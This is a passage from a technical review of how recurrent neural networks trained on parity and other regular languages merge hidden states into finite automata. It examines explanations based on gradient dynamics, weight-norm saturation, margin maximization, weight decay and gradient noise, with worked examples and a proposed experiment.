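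C < N·G^(n−m),

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data n is 0, because every string has its own label.

According to this condition, states merge only when the strings are long enough, the training set is large enough and the initial weights are small enough. For m = 5 and n = 0, halving G from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the right-hand side 32 times larger.

Greater string length also hinders merging, because longer strings have fewer continuations in the data. When the training set stops at ten symbols, a five-symbol string has 63 continuations and a ten-symbol string has only the empty one. N roughly halves with each added symbol, so by this formula longer strings merge more readily only if G is below about one half. The main experiment started from a tenth of the usual weight scale, which should put G well below one half.

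Since C is unknown, the condition predicts the direction of each effect but not the exact point at which merging begins.

### The parity experiments

The network in the main experiment had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it for 1,000 passes in batches of 128 strings. The experiment therefore included some gradient noise, although the theory has none.

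The extracted automaton started with few states and random outputs, grew into the complete tree, and then shrank as states merged. As in state merging, the mergers create loops, which let a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols handle much longer ones. Suppose the state for a ten-symbol string merges with the state for an eight-symbol string. Appending a 1 to either string now leads to the same hidden state, because the update depends only on the current hidden state and the next symbol. The network therefore gives the new eleven-symbol string the same answer as the nine-symbol string, which it has already learned.

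Once every ten-symbol string shares a state with a shorter string, every transition leads to a state the network already has. The automaton is then finite and can process strings of any length, so the loss dropped at all lengths together instead of first at 11 symbols and then at 12. The network generalized at every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

The most informative experiment varied the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. Accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols jumped from chance (50%) to 100% across a sharp boundary. The networks that generalized had more data and smaller initial weights, as the theory predicts. They also ended with fewer states. Every network fitted its training data, so the fit alone cannot explain the difference.

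The count of merged pairs is weaker evidence than it first appears. Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 pairs that merged, and in every pair the two states agreed on all possible future outputs. But in parity, two states that are not equivalent already need different outputs before the network reads another symbol. If they merged, the network would get at least one of the two strings wrong. A network that fits its training data will therefore pass this test whatever caused its states to merge.

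### Why redundant states remain

The condition predicts that short strings may keep separate states even when longer equivalent strings merge. In the parity network, states merged only when the shorter string of a pair reached a certain length, and many equivalent pairs above that length stayed separate. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the two states in some of these pairs never came close to each other during training. If so, a model of nearby states would not apply to them.

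The redundancy may have been substantial. The 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols form about 1.05 million equivalent pairs. If the 103,460 mergers came from a single network and covered all of these strings, only about a tenth of those pairs merged.

A network can reach zero loss without merging all of its equivalent states. Perfect generalization requires only enough mergers to make the automaton finite. At zero loss the gradient is also zero, so gradient descent without weight decay or noise does not move the network any closer to the minimal DFA.

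This limits how far the theory can explain Merrill and Tsilivis's result. Their networks may have kept merging states after reaching 100% accuracy because some loss remained, but the two-state model leaves out the weight decay they used and the kind of loss that classifiers usually minimize.

### Why the tree grows first

In the model described so far, an equivalent pair only gets closer, so the model cannot explain why the automaton first grows into a tree. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore use a second version, which centres the linear approximation on a fixed point instead of the moving midpoint. Both states can then drift in the same direction, and if one moves faster, the distance between them grows for a while.

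In a simplified example, the output equals the hidden state, the target is 1, and two hidden states start at 0, one with three times the learning rate of the other. At time t, the slow state is at 1 − e^(−t) and the fast one at 1 − e^(−3t). A gap opens between them only because their learning rates differ. It grows to about 0.38 at t = 0.55, then shrinks to 0.05 by t = 3, because the fast state has almost stopped near the target and the slow one is catching up.

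In an RNN, the effective learning rate should grow with the length of the string, because the network applies the same recurrent weights once per symbol, so a change to those weights affects the hidden state of a longer string more times. Pairs of strings whose lengths differ greatly should therefore separate more often before merging, and they did in the experiment. The number of states peaked and then fell, and equivalent pairs that separated and later merged accounted for the whole drop.

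As states move apart, the linear approximation becomes less accurate. To measure the error, van Rossem and Saxe compared the first-order and second-order terms of the output map for 100 randomly chosen pairs. For the pairs that merged, the first-order term remained at least ten times larger on average throughout training, so the approximation seems reasonable for them.

### Other tasks and networks

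Parity is an unusually easy case because the correct output reveals the state. In the language without aaa, strings with the same correct output can have different states. For example, two ten-symbol strings ending in ba and baa may both belong to the language, but only the first still belongs if another a is added. If the training data stop at ten symbols, they contain no continuation of either string that would show this difference. The two-state model would then allow the strings' states to merge, even though they should stay separate.

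A real network might avoid the mistake because it processes these strings with the same weights as shorter ones, whose continuations do appear in the data. The model does not include these shared weights, so we cannot use it to tell whether they would be enough to prevent the mistake.

Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on languages other than parity, using tasks generated from random automata with one to seven states. They show one example, in which the learned automaton matches the correct one after minimization, and describe the other results as qualitatively similar. They do not give a success rate or report how often states merged incorrectly, so the evidence is less detailed than for parity.

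Replacing ReLU with tanh also gave similar results on parity, with initial weights ten times smaller than in the main experiment. This brings the theory closer to the tanh networks that Merrill and Tsilivis studied. Adding a jump to the output map, which breaks the assumption of continuity, made the training curves noisier but left the pattern in place. In a transformer, the hidden states did not show a clear pattern of merging.

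### What the model leaves out

The model describes two nearby states in isolation, but in a network every weight update moves thousands of hidden states at once. This simplification can fail on XOR, a task with four inputs and two labels. The 2024 theory predicts that inputs with the same label will merge if the initial weights are small. A 20-layer network merged both same-label pairs, but a two-layer network merged only one. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the failure to the smaller network's limited flexibility, and they see no clear way to extend the two-point theory to larger datasets.

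The theory also does not explain what keeps hidden states together over very long strings. States that count as merged can still differ slightly, and over thousands of symbols these differences could grow, as in Kolen's example, until the network gives a wrong answer.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a large class of recurrent networks, called affine networks, cannot correct such errors. In these networks, reading a symbol applies a fixed linear map to the hidden state and adds a constant. In a parity task, reading 11 should return both the even and the odd state to where they started. An affine map that does this exactly also leaves the difference between the two states unchanged, so an error in that direction neither grows nor shrinks, however many times the network reads 11.

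A tanh network can do better than an affine one because its response depends on the current hidden state. When Chung and colleagues added noise to the hidden states of a tanh RNN, the error shrank as the network read more symbols. After training on strings of up to 60 symbols, tanh RNNs kept at least 90% accuracy at 1,000 symbols on parity and two harder tasks. Most affine networks failed at shorter lengths on at least one task, although several also reached 1,000 symbols on parity. To generalize reliably, a network therefore seems to need both to merge states during training and, separately, to correct errors while reading, and the two-state model addresses only merging.

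Training can move some networks away from a working automaton. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied linear RNNs that update the hidden state by reflecting it and then adding a vector that depends on the input. Trained on parity strings of 32 symbols, they scored 100% at that length but only 50% at 512 symbols. Without the added vector, the same design scored 100% at both lengths.

Howe then built an exact solution to parity by hand, with the added vector set to zero, and continued training. The vector grew, and accuracy at 512 symbols fell from 100% to 50%. Removing the vector after training restored perfect accuracy, so the correct automaton was still present in the reflections. A likely cause of the vector's growth is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as output scores grow, even when every answer is right. The added vector can make the hidden state longer, which reflections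 cannot do. The experiments used one type of network, with five random seeds per setting, but they are a counterexample to the idea that training past a perfect fit always makes an automaton easier to find.

It is also uncertain whether merging extends to messier data. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), recurrent networks trained on short arithmetic examples went on to solve much longer ones, but the paper notes that low training loss does not guarantee a correct algorithm. More directly, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that one approach to training simple RNNs worked well on simple datasets but did not produce well-separated hidden states on challenging real-world ones. The paper instead proposes a training objective that matches the structure of a finite-state transducer (an automaton that also produces output) and supervises every hidden state in a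 training example.

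## How growing weights make hidden units nearly binary

Merrill and Tsilivis offered an explanation of implicit merging that they labelled speculative. The norm of their networks' weights (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) grew during training. Larger weights push tanh units towards −1 or 1, where a network behaves like a finite automaton, so longer training might make the automaton easier to extract.

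In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, states merge because they share the same targets. Growing weights could instead draw hidden states together merely because the inputs to their units have the same signs.

### Why the weights keep growing

Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its output scores by a constant above 1 always lowers the cross-entropy loss, as Varma and colleagues prove in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). The correct score is already the highest, so multiplication widens the gap between it and the other scores without changing any predicted label. Prieto and colleagues found that gradients came to align with this scaling after their networks had fitted the training data.

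In a tanh RNN, larger output weights alone can scale up the scores. The hidden states do not depend on the output weights, so the loss can fall and the total norm can rise without any unit becoming more saturated. Saturation depends on the recurrent and input weights, U and V in the update rule. Merrill and Tsilivis report that the overall norm grew, but not how much each layer's weights grew.

The speed of growth depends on the optimizer. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent increases the norm only as (log t)^(1/M) after t steps, where M is the number of layers in a plain ReLU network. Even with M = 1, the norm only roughly doubles between a thousand steps and a million. Adam and AdamW increase the norm faster because they divide each weight's gradient by a running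 average of its size, so the steps barely shrink as the gradient fades. According to Barron and colleagues, this lasts until the gradient is about as small as ε, a constant (usually 10⁻⁸) that prevents division by zero. Merrill and Tsilivis used AdamW, so their weights could have grown much faster than the logarithmic rate.

### What larger weights do to a tanh unit

Suppose a tanh unit receives the input 0.5 after one string and 1.5 after another. Its outputs are 0.46 and 0.91. If the weights become four times larger, the inputs become 2 and 6, and the outputs move closer together, to 0.96 and nearly 1. If the two inputs have opposite signs, larger weights move the outputs apart. The table gives the gap between the two outputs for three pairs of inputs.

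| Weights multiplied by | Inputs 0.5 and 1.5 | Inputs 0.1 and 0.3 | Inputs −0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.192 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.454 | 0.760 |
| 16 | 0.0000002 | 0.078 | 1.843 |

Saturation removes differences of degree and enlarges differences of sign. The middle pair shows that the path need not be smooth: the gap more than doubles before it closes. Moderate growth could therefore raise the number of distinct states for a while, even if further growth lowers it. (In a real RNN, larger weights also change the previous hidden state, so the inputs would not scale by exactly these factors.)

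### The infinite-norm limit

In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) multiplied all of a network's weights by N and studied the limit as N goes to infinity. Each tanh becomes a step function with the values −1 and 1, so a simple RNN with k units has at most 2^k hidden states. Merrill proved that the languages such networks accept in this limit are exactly the regular languages. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) call the result a saturated network and compare several designs. Saturated simple RNNs and GRUs have a fixed number of states however long the string is. A saturated LSTM can still count because it has a separate memory cell that can grow without bound, so saturation would not reduce it to a finite automaton.

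The 100 units in Merrill and Tsilivis's networks allow a finite but very large number of sign patterns, about 10³⁰, and many of these may represent the same automaton state. Merrill's construction of an RNN from a DFA has this redundancy. The RNN's hidden state records the automaton's previous state and the latest symbol, which for parity gives four combinations. "Even, then 0" and "Odd, then 1" both mean that the string now has even parity, but they have different sign patterns.

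Some of this redundancy is unavoidable because a simple RNN cannot represent parity with just two hidden states, however long it trains. Each unit's input is the sum of a term from the old hidden state and a term from the new symbol. Suppose 1 contributes at least as much as 0 to some unit's input. Then, from either state, reading 1 leaves the unit at least as high as reading 0 does. From Even, 1 leads to Odd and 0 leads to Even, so the unit is at least as high in Odd as in Even. From Odd, 1 leads to Even and 0 leads to Odd, so the unit is also at least as high in Even as in Odd. The unit must therefore have the same value in both states. The same reasoning applies if 0 contributes more, so every unit would have the same value in both states, making Even and Odd identical.

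This argument works for any activation function that never decreases, including ReLU. Applied around a cycle of three states, it also rules out a three-state network for Tomita 6, the language Merrill and Tsilivis use in their main comparison of epochs. Some redundant states before minimization therefore come from the architecture and are not evidence that training stopped too early.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained a network on Tomita 3 that used only 4 of its 20 units, all of them nearly binary. Its hidden states formed eight clusters, and minimization reduced these to five states, the correct number for their version of the task, which adds a separator symbol. The other 16 units stayed near 0, so a network can become discrete without every unit moving to −1 or 1.

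### The link to margin maximization

Training can change the direction of the weight vector as well as its length. Consider a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and two training examples, (2, 0) and (0, 1), both in the positive class. Their scores are 2w₁ and w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 7 the scores are 14 and 7, so both answers are right, but the loss is about a thousand times more sensitive to the second score. Gradient descent therefore increases w₂ about 550 times as fast as w₁. Over time the weights approach the direction (1, 2), where the two scores are equal. This direction maximizes the smallest margin per unit of weight length, which is 0.89 there, compared with 0.71 at the start.

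A similar result holds for homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms, in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Lyu and Li proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) that, once such a network separates its training data, gradient descent tends towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases the direction is not even a local optimum.

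Newer theorems cover more networks and optimizers. Cai and colleagues extend the result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that the margin training favours depends on the optimizer. The margin is measured relative to the ordinary norm of the weights for gradient descent with momentum, and relative to the largest single weight for Adam. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges, the learning rate decays and Adam's ε is zero.

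A stable direction matters because weights that grow along it take the network toward the saturated limit that Merrill defined. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights grow at the same rate. Growth in the output layer alone would not meet this condition.

Even so, margin maximization does not by itself explain merging. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights by a constant only lengthens the activation vectors in each layer without changing the angles between them, so cosine similarity would show no merging. Scaling does merge states in tanh networks, but these theorems do not cover those networks because Cai and colleagues' definition excludes components with bounded outputs, such as tanh. The theorems also assign one degree L to all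 examples, whereas in a ReLU RNN the effective degree would grow with the length of the string because the recurrent weights act once per symbol.

### Do trained networks saturate?

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues tracked T5, a language model with 220 million weights, across 104 training checkpoints. The norm of its weights grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps, and their direction changed less and less. To measure saturation, they multiplied a model's weights by 1,000 and computed the cosine similarity between its representations before and after. The similarity was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet, another pretrained model, and about 0 for randomly initialized models other than T5. It reached 1.00 in smaller transformers that they trained themselves.

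These measurements support the claim that large weights lead to saturation better than they support the proposed cause of the growth. For most of training, T5's updates were almost perpendicular to its weights. If the weights had grown because scaling up correct answers lowers the loss, the updates should have pointed along them. By Pythagoras' theorem, a perpendicular step adds its squared length to the squared norm of the weights, so steps of equal size make the norm grow as √t even if larger weights don't lower the loss.

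Small RNNs do not always saturate. Merrill trained simple RNNs with two hidden units on strings of n a's followed by n b's and a c, with n up to 1,000. The networks predicted the symbols with 100% accuracy for n between 2,000 and 2,200. A saturated network with two units has at most four states and could not count that far, so these networks must have relied on small differences between hidden values. With a little noise in the hidden state, accuracy fell to 49.9%. The networks trained without noise learned the kind of representation that *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) considers too impractical to learn and excludes with the simplifying assumption of saturation.

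Regular languages do not require such fine distinctions, so saturation would do less harm to networks that learn them. But when Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks on regular languages, a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1 unless they trained with noise. Their training also penalized large weights, which may have prevented the weight growth that Merrill and Tsilivis observed.

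States can merge without saturation, as they did in van Rossem and Saxe's ReLU network, whose units have no upper limit. Saturation could still be the main cause of merging in Merrill and Tsilivis's tanh networks.

### How far weight decay limits the growth

AdamW includes weight decay, which limited how large the weights in Merrill and Tsilivis's networks could grow. In Barron and colleagues' analysis of AdamW, a weight stops changing when its decay, λ times its size, balances the normalized gradient step. That step is at most 1, so no weight can settle at a size above 1/λ. With PyTorch's default λ of 0.01, the limit is 100, far more than a tanh unit needs to saturate.

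Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues also varied λ while training transformers for one epoch. Large values stopped the norm from growing, but the researchers thought it would probably grow at λ = 0.01. They place the threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, so the default may be close to it.

The margins may level off before the weights reach their limit. Barron and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with strong weight decay (λ = 1) and a loss function free of rounding errors. The margins settled near log(1/ε), about 18.4 for the usual ε, but kept rising when there was no weight decay.

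With the standard loss in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient on the correct score rounds to zero earlier, at a margin of about 16.6. Adam's running average of gradient size then shrinks. When some margins fall back below 16.6, their gradients return, and Adam divides them by a very small number, which makes the step so large that the training loss jumps. Such jumps might also explain some of the upward spikes in Merrill and Tsilivis's state counts, but Merrill and Tsilivis do not report the margins needed to check this.

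### An experiment to separate the explanations

Merrill and Tsilivis did not intervene on the norm, so longer training could have caused both its growth and the fall in the number of states, without one causing the other. A direct test would start from the network at epoch 2 and continue in three ways.

| Continuation from epoch 2 | If saturation causes merging | If gradient descent merges equivalent states directly |
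|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | count falls | count falls |
| Training with the norms of U and V held fixed | count stays about the same | count falls |
| No training, U and V multiplied by a constant | count falls | count stays about the same |

To hold the norms fixed, the experimenter would rescale U, V and any biases in the recurrent layer after every step. The output weights should remain free to grow so that the loss can keep falling, as it does in ordinary training. Fixing only the total norm would not be enough, because U and V could grow while the output weights shrank. Even with separate limits, the weights into one unit can grow while those into another shrink, so the experimenter should also measure how close the units' values are to −1 and 1.

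The version without training needs only a saved checkpoint, but multiplying the weights can change the network's answers, so its state count is informative only if accuracy stays at 100%. All three versions would need several networks with different starting weights and a range of values for the merging tolerance κ. If the count fell both with fixed norms and with scaling alone, each mechanism could reduce the number of states, and the size of each drop would indicate how much that mechanism could contribute.

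## How weight decay and gradient noise change a network at zero loss

In van Rossem and Saxe's model, the loss can reach zero while two equivalent hidden states are still apart, and plain gradient descent then leaves them apart. Weight decay and gradient noise keep changing the weights after that. Either can merge the two states, but either can also change the weights a great deal without reducing the number of hidden states.

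### The zero-loss manifold

Suppose a network has D weights and must fit n training examples, each with a single number as its target. Fitting them perfectly means solving n equations in D unknowns. If the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the weights are linearly independent, the solutions form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions, as Li and colleagues note. With 10,000 weights and 2,000 examples, for instance, the weights could move along this surface in 8,000 independent directions without changing any output on the training data. Such a move may change the network's outputs on new data, or it may change only its hidden states.

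The zero-loss surface can have points where it is not smooth. For example, if fitting the data requires ab = 0 for two weights a and b, the solutions are the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proves that smooth networks with enough weights have no such points for almost every choice of targets. The theorem allows exceptions that have probability zero, and labels that are all exactly 0 or 1 have probability zero, so it does not settle whether such points occur in tasks like parity.

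### Weight decay: a fast fit, then a slow drift

Boursier and colleagues model training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With loss F and decay strength λ, the weights follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

As λ approaches zero, the fast fit and the slow drift described in the first section separate completely. Over any fixed stretch of time, the path converges to the one the network would take without decay, which ends at some point w* on a manifold M of minima. With time rescaled as s = λt, the slow drift converges to the solution of

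dw/ds = −P(w)w, starting from w*,

where P(w) is the orthogonal projection onto the directions along M. Decay pulls the weights straight towards the origin, and the loss cancels the part of that pull that would take them off M. The squared norm falls at the rate 2‖P(w)w‖² until the remaining pull is perpendicular to M. The weights may come to rest there even if M contains a solution with a smaller norm elsewhere.

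The proof requires a smooth loss and a path that stays bounded without weight decay. M must also be a smooth manifold of local minima, with the loss curving upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction off it. A ReLU network violates the smoothness condition, but Boursier and colleagues observed the same two phases in one.

An example with a single weight shows why the theorem excludes classifiers that separate their training data. Suppose the weight w equals the margin, with cross-entropy loss and a penalty of λw²/2. The weight settles near 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and near 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. This value keeps growing as λ shrinks, so there is no fixed manifold to drift along. Merrill and Tsilivis's networks probably fall outside the theorem for this reason, and also because AdamW does not follow the plain gradient.

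Musat independently reached a very similar result for squared error and illustrates it with a model that should learn to add three numbers. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and its only training example is the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3. Suppose the weights start at (3, 0, 1), the loss is half the squared error and λ is 0.001.

| Time | Weights | Squared norm | Output for (1, 1, 1) | Output for (1, 2, 3) |
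|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0, 1) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | (2.66, −0.33, 0.67) | 7.64 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 1,000 | (1.61, 0.51, 0.88) | 3.63 | 3.00 | 5.26 |
| 5,000 | (1.01, 0.99, 1.00) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.98 |

The gradient always points along the training input, so fitting subtracts the same amount from each weight and brings them to about (8/3, −1/3, 2/3). These weights fit the example but give 4 for the input (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6. The starting weights gave 6 by coincidence. Decay then shrinks the differences between the weights in proportion to e^(−λt), while the loss holds their sum near 3. The weights therefore approach (1, 1, 1), and the output for (1, 2, 3) approaches 6.

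Decay corrects this model only because addition is the smallest-norm rule that fits the example. The rule 3x₁ fits equally well, and if it were the correct rule, the same drift would move the model away from it.

Musat also proves that the loss hardly interferes with the drift. Near the manifold, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, with an error proportional to the distance. Decay holds the weights at a distance of order λ, where the gradient is also of order λ. The loss therefore moves the weights along the manifold at a speed of order λ², while decay moves them at a speed of order λ.

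### What a smaller norm does to hidden states

In the adding model, the number of states can fall or rise as the norm falls. Suppose a later layer reads the model's output as a hidden value. At weights (8/3, −1/3, 2/3), the eight inputs made up of 0s and 1s produce eight different hidden values. At (1, 1, 1), they produce only four, from 0 to 3. But if the weights had started at (3, 0, 0), which also fits the example, the same drift would have increased the number of values from two to four.

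Rank can fall without any states merging. Boursier and colleagues generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and fitted half of its entries with a product of two factors that allowed a rank of up to 10. By about time 1 the fit was good, but the singular values of the product were large. From about time 100, all but three decayed towards zero, and by about time 10,000 the product matched the true matrix, including the entries left out of training. This happened because the smallest possible squared norm of the two factors is twice the sum of the product's singular values, so reducing the norm favours a product of low rank. The twenty rows of a rank-3 matrix lie in a three-dimensional space, but they can all be different points in it.

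Weight decay can also merge a network's internal states without changing the function it computes. For example, a network with two linear hidden units might be trained on the four inputs (±1, ±1) to output x₁. The first unit represents x₁ correctly. The second holds u·x₂, which the output layer multiplies by v, so a perfect fit requires uv = 0.

Suppose v has reached zero while u is still 1. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) need the same output, but their hidden states are 2 apart. This is the case in van Rossem and Saxe's model where the output becomes flat before the states merge. Gradient descent alone stops there, but weight decay keeps shrinking u as e^(−λt) without changing the loss, so the four hidden states become two.

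Weight decay is more constrained in an RNN because the same recurrent weights act on every hidden state. A weight that separates two redundant states may also separate two states that the task has to distinguish, and in that case shrinking it would raise the loss.

Weight decay on the output layer also affects the hidden states. Musat analyses a two-layer network whose output layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. The hidden layer then changes to reduce the sum of its own squared norm and that of the output weights it requires.

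Suppose two inputs have hidden vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them. If both targets are 1, the output weights need a squared norm of at least 2/(1 + cos θ), which is 2 when the vectors are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If the targets are 1 and −1, the minimum is 2/(1 − cos θ), which grows without limit as the vectors approach each other. Weight decay penalises this norm, so it tends to draw together the hidden vectors of inputs with the same target and separate those with opposite targets, even though the training loss stays at zero. In an RNN, two strings with the same target now may need different outputs later, so decay may draw together states that should stay separate.

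Musat simulated these dynamics for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the number pairs as training data. The vectors for the 37 numbers gradually moved from random positions into circles, while training loss stayed at zero. The new arrangement was much more regular, and the network began to generalize, but each number still had to have its own position, because no two numbers are interchangeable in addition. Musat did not count the distinct hidden states among pairs with the same sum.

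### How random errors produce a steady drift

Label noise is a new random number, with mean zero, added to the target at each training step. It moves the weights in a consistent direction. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) shows what determines that direction.

The two-weight network from the first section shows how the drift arises. With input 1, its output is ab and its target is 1. Let e be the output minus the noisy target. One step of gradient descent on e²/2 replaces a by a − ηeb and b by b − ηea, where η is the learning rate. Squaring both and subtracting gives

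new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²e²).

The terms proportional to e cancel, leaving only terms in e², so positive and negative errors both shrink the difference between a² and b². Starting from (4, ¼), the weights drift close to (1, 1), as they do under weight decay. Halving a² − b² takes about 26,000 steps with η = 0.01 and noise of ±0.5, and about four times as many with half that learning rate.

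For a general network f with n training inputs, Blanc and colleagues found that label noise reduces the quantity

R(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ; w)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. R measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training data. At zero loss it is proportional to the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, so a lower R means a flatter minimum. In the two-weight network, R is a² + b².

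Yang, Tang and Tu (2022) illustrate the mechanism in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* with a valley whose loss is ½k(x)y², where x is the position along the valley floor, y is the displacement from the floor, and k(x) is the steepness of the walls. Gradient descent changes x at the rate −½k′(x)y², which is zero on the floor, where y = 0. But noise repeatedly pushes the weights up one wall or the other, and y² is positive on both sides, so x moves towards where the walls are less steep.

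Stronger gradient noise helps training find flatter regions only within a certain range. If the floor of the loss valley slopes slightly, weak noise leaves the weights at its lowest point, and only noise above a threshold moves them to a flatter region with a somewhat higher loss. Above that threshold, more noise speeds up the search for flatter regions, until it becomes so strong that training diverges.

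Blanc and colleagues proved the drift only locally. If R can still fall along the manifold, the weights move a distance of order η^0.4 in η^(−1.6) steps, with high probability. For η = 0.001, this is a distance of order 0.06 in about 63,000 steps. Li and colleagues extended the analysis to 1/η² steps, a million in this example, over which the weights can travel a substantial distance. In the limit of small η, with time measured in units of 1/η² steps, they follow

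dw/dt = −(c/4) P(w)∇tr H(w),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, tr H is the sum of its curvatures and c is the strength of the noise. This has the same form as the flow under weight decay, but with curvature in place of the norm. No randomness is left in the limit. The proof assumes a smooth loss and a path that never leaves the region from which gradient flow returns to the manifold.

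Label noise and weight decay can have different effects. In the adding model, the gradient of the output is the input, so R is the same for all weights, and label noise would leave the weights near (8/3, −1/3, 2/3) indefinitely. But in the network with the irrelevant input x₂, u and v follow the same equation as a and b. If v is zero, label noise shrinks u and merges the redundant pairs, as weight decay does.

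Weight decay and label noise also act on different time scales, so an experimenter could tell them apart by changing the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, the drift from weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps and the drift from label noise takes about 1/η², where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps states take to merge if weight decay is responsible, and quadruple it if label noise is. This test would not apply directly to Adam, which rescales the gradients.

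Blanc and colleagues also studied the hidden activations of a two-layer tanh network of any width, trained on a single example. They proved that at any local minimum of R on the zero-loss manifold, every hidden unit has activation β, −β or 0, for some shared value β. Noise can thus equalize the magnitudes of the nonzero activations without pushing them to −1 or 1. When no unit is at 0, all the activations have the same magnitude, as Merrill and Tsilivis's Proposition 1 requires. Because the theorem covers only one input, it cannot show whether different inputs would come to share a hidden state.

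Label noise has the same effect as ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, once with its target slightly too high and once slightly too low. No network can fit both targets, so the gradient noise never fades. Strings from a formal language have consistent labels, so this kind of drift is less likely to explain compression in networks trained on them.

### Sparser activity in a navigation network

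Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, looked for this drift in hidden activity. They simulated an agent walking along a corridor with textured walls and trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to predict what the agent would see next. They added Gaussian noise to every weight update and continued training long after the loss had levelled off.

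The loss fell quickly and then stayed about the same. Over a period orders of magnitude longer, the share of units that responded to at least one input gradually fell. The units that stayed active became more informative about the agent's position.

The researchers then ran 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, typically with 100 hidden units and 10 million training steps. In almost all runs without label noise, the share of active units fell long after the loss had converged. Larger noise changed the speed of this decline by orders of magnitude but not the final sparsity. With label noise, fewer units became inactive, though the number of units each input activated still fell. Gradient descent without noise produced no change after the loss converged.

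Adam also made activity sparser without added noise. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling of gradients acts like noise near the zero-loss manifold. If so, an optimizer like the one Merrill and Tsilivis used could cause drift even on data with consistent labels.

Ratzon and colleagues measured flatness as well as activity and found that the two were closely linked. When a ReLU unit is silent for every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the output, so the loss has no curvature in those directions. Noise in the weight updates tends to reduce the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so small curvatures shrink fastest and units fall silent. Ratzon and colleagues expect other architectures and kinds of noise to change activity in different ways.

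Sparser activity does not imply fewer hidden states. In an extreme case, each of 50 positions in the corridor could activate a different unit. Activity would be as sparse as possible, but the network would have 50 hidden states at right angles to one another, so a cosine test would merge none of them. The number of units that are ever active limits only the rank. If that number is 20, the hidden states span at most 20 dimensions. Ratzon and colleagues did not count states, and the greater spatial information per unit is not evidence that positions were merging.

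### Drift without a preferred direction

Activity can also become sparser when nothing pulls the weights towards flat minima. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) modelled drift as a random walk among weight settings that all give exactly the right output. Their main simulations had 15 inputs, 12 hidden units and eight input patterns. Each unit's output was 0 for negative input, then rose linearly until it levelled off at 5. They called a unit engaged if its output was between 0 and 5.

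As the weights wandered, the share of engaged units dropped and then stayed low, though individual units kept switching. An activity of 2 requires an input of exactly 2, but any negative input gives 0 and any input above 5 gives 5. If the weights can be large, far more weight settings therefore put units at 0 or 5 than in between. A random walk spends most of its time where most of the settings are, so few units stay engaged.

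The norm of the weights rose during this process until it reached a ceiling that Natrajan and Fitzgerald had set. In other runs, which started with more units engaged, activity became sparser while the sizes of the weights stayed about the same. This kind of simplification therefore does not require a smaller norm. Because a unit at either limit does not respond to small changes in its input, the resulting networks were also more robust to changes in their weights, as one would expect at a flat minimum. Robustness was a by-product here, whereas in Ratzon and colleagues' account the noise favours robust solutions directly.

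Li and colleagues' theorem suggests that both processes can operate together. When noise is equally strong in all directions, the limiting motion is a random walk on the manifold combined with a drift towards lower curvature, on the same time scale. Either could make activity sparser. Label noise makes the drift easier to isolate because it acts only perpendicular to the manifold, leaving no random walk in the limit. Activity still became sparser in Ratzon and colleagues' label-noise runs, which supports a directed drift. The random walk may also have contributed to the greater loss of active units under noise in the weight updates.

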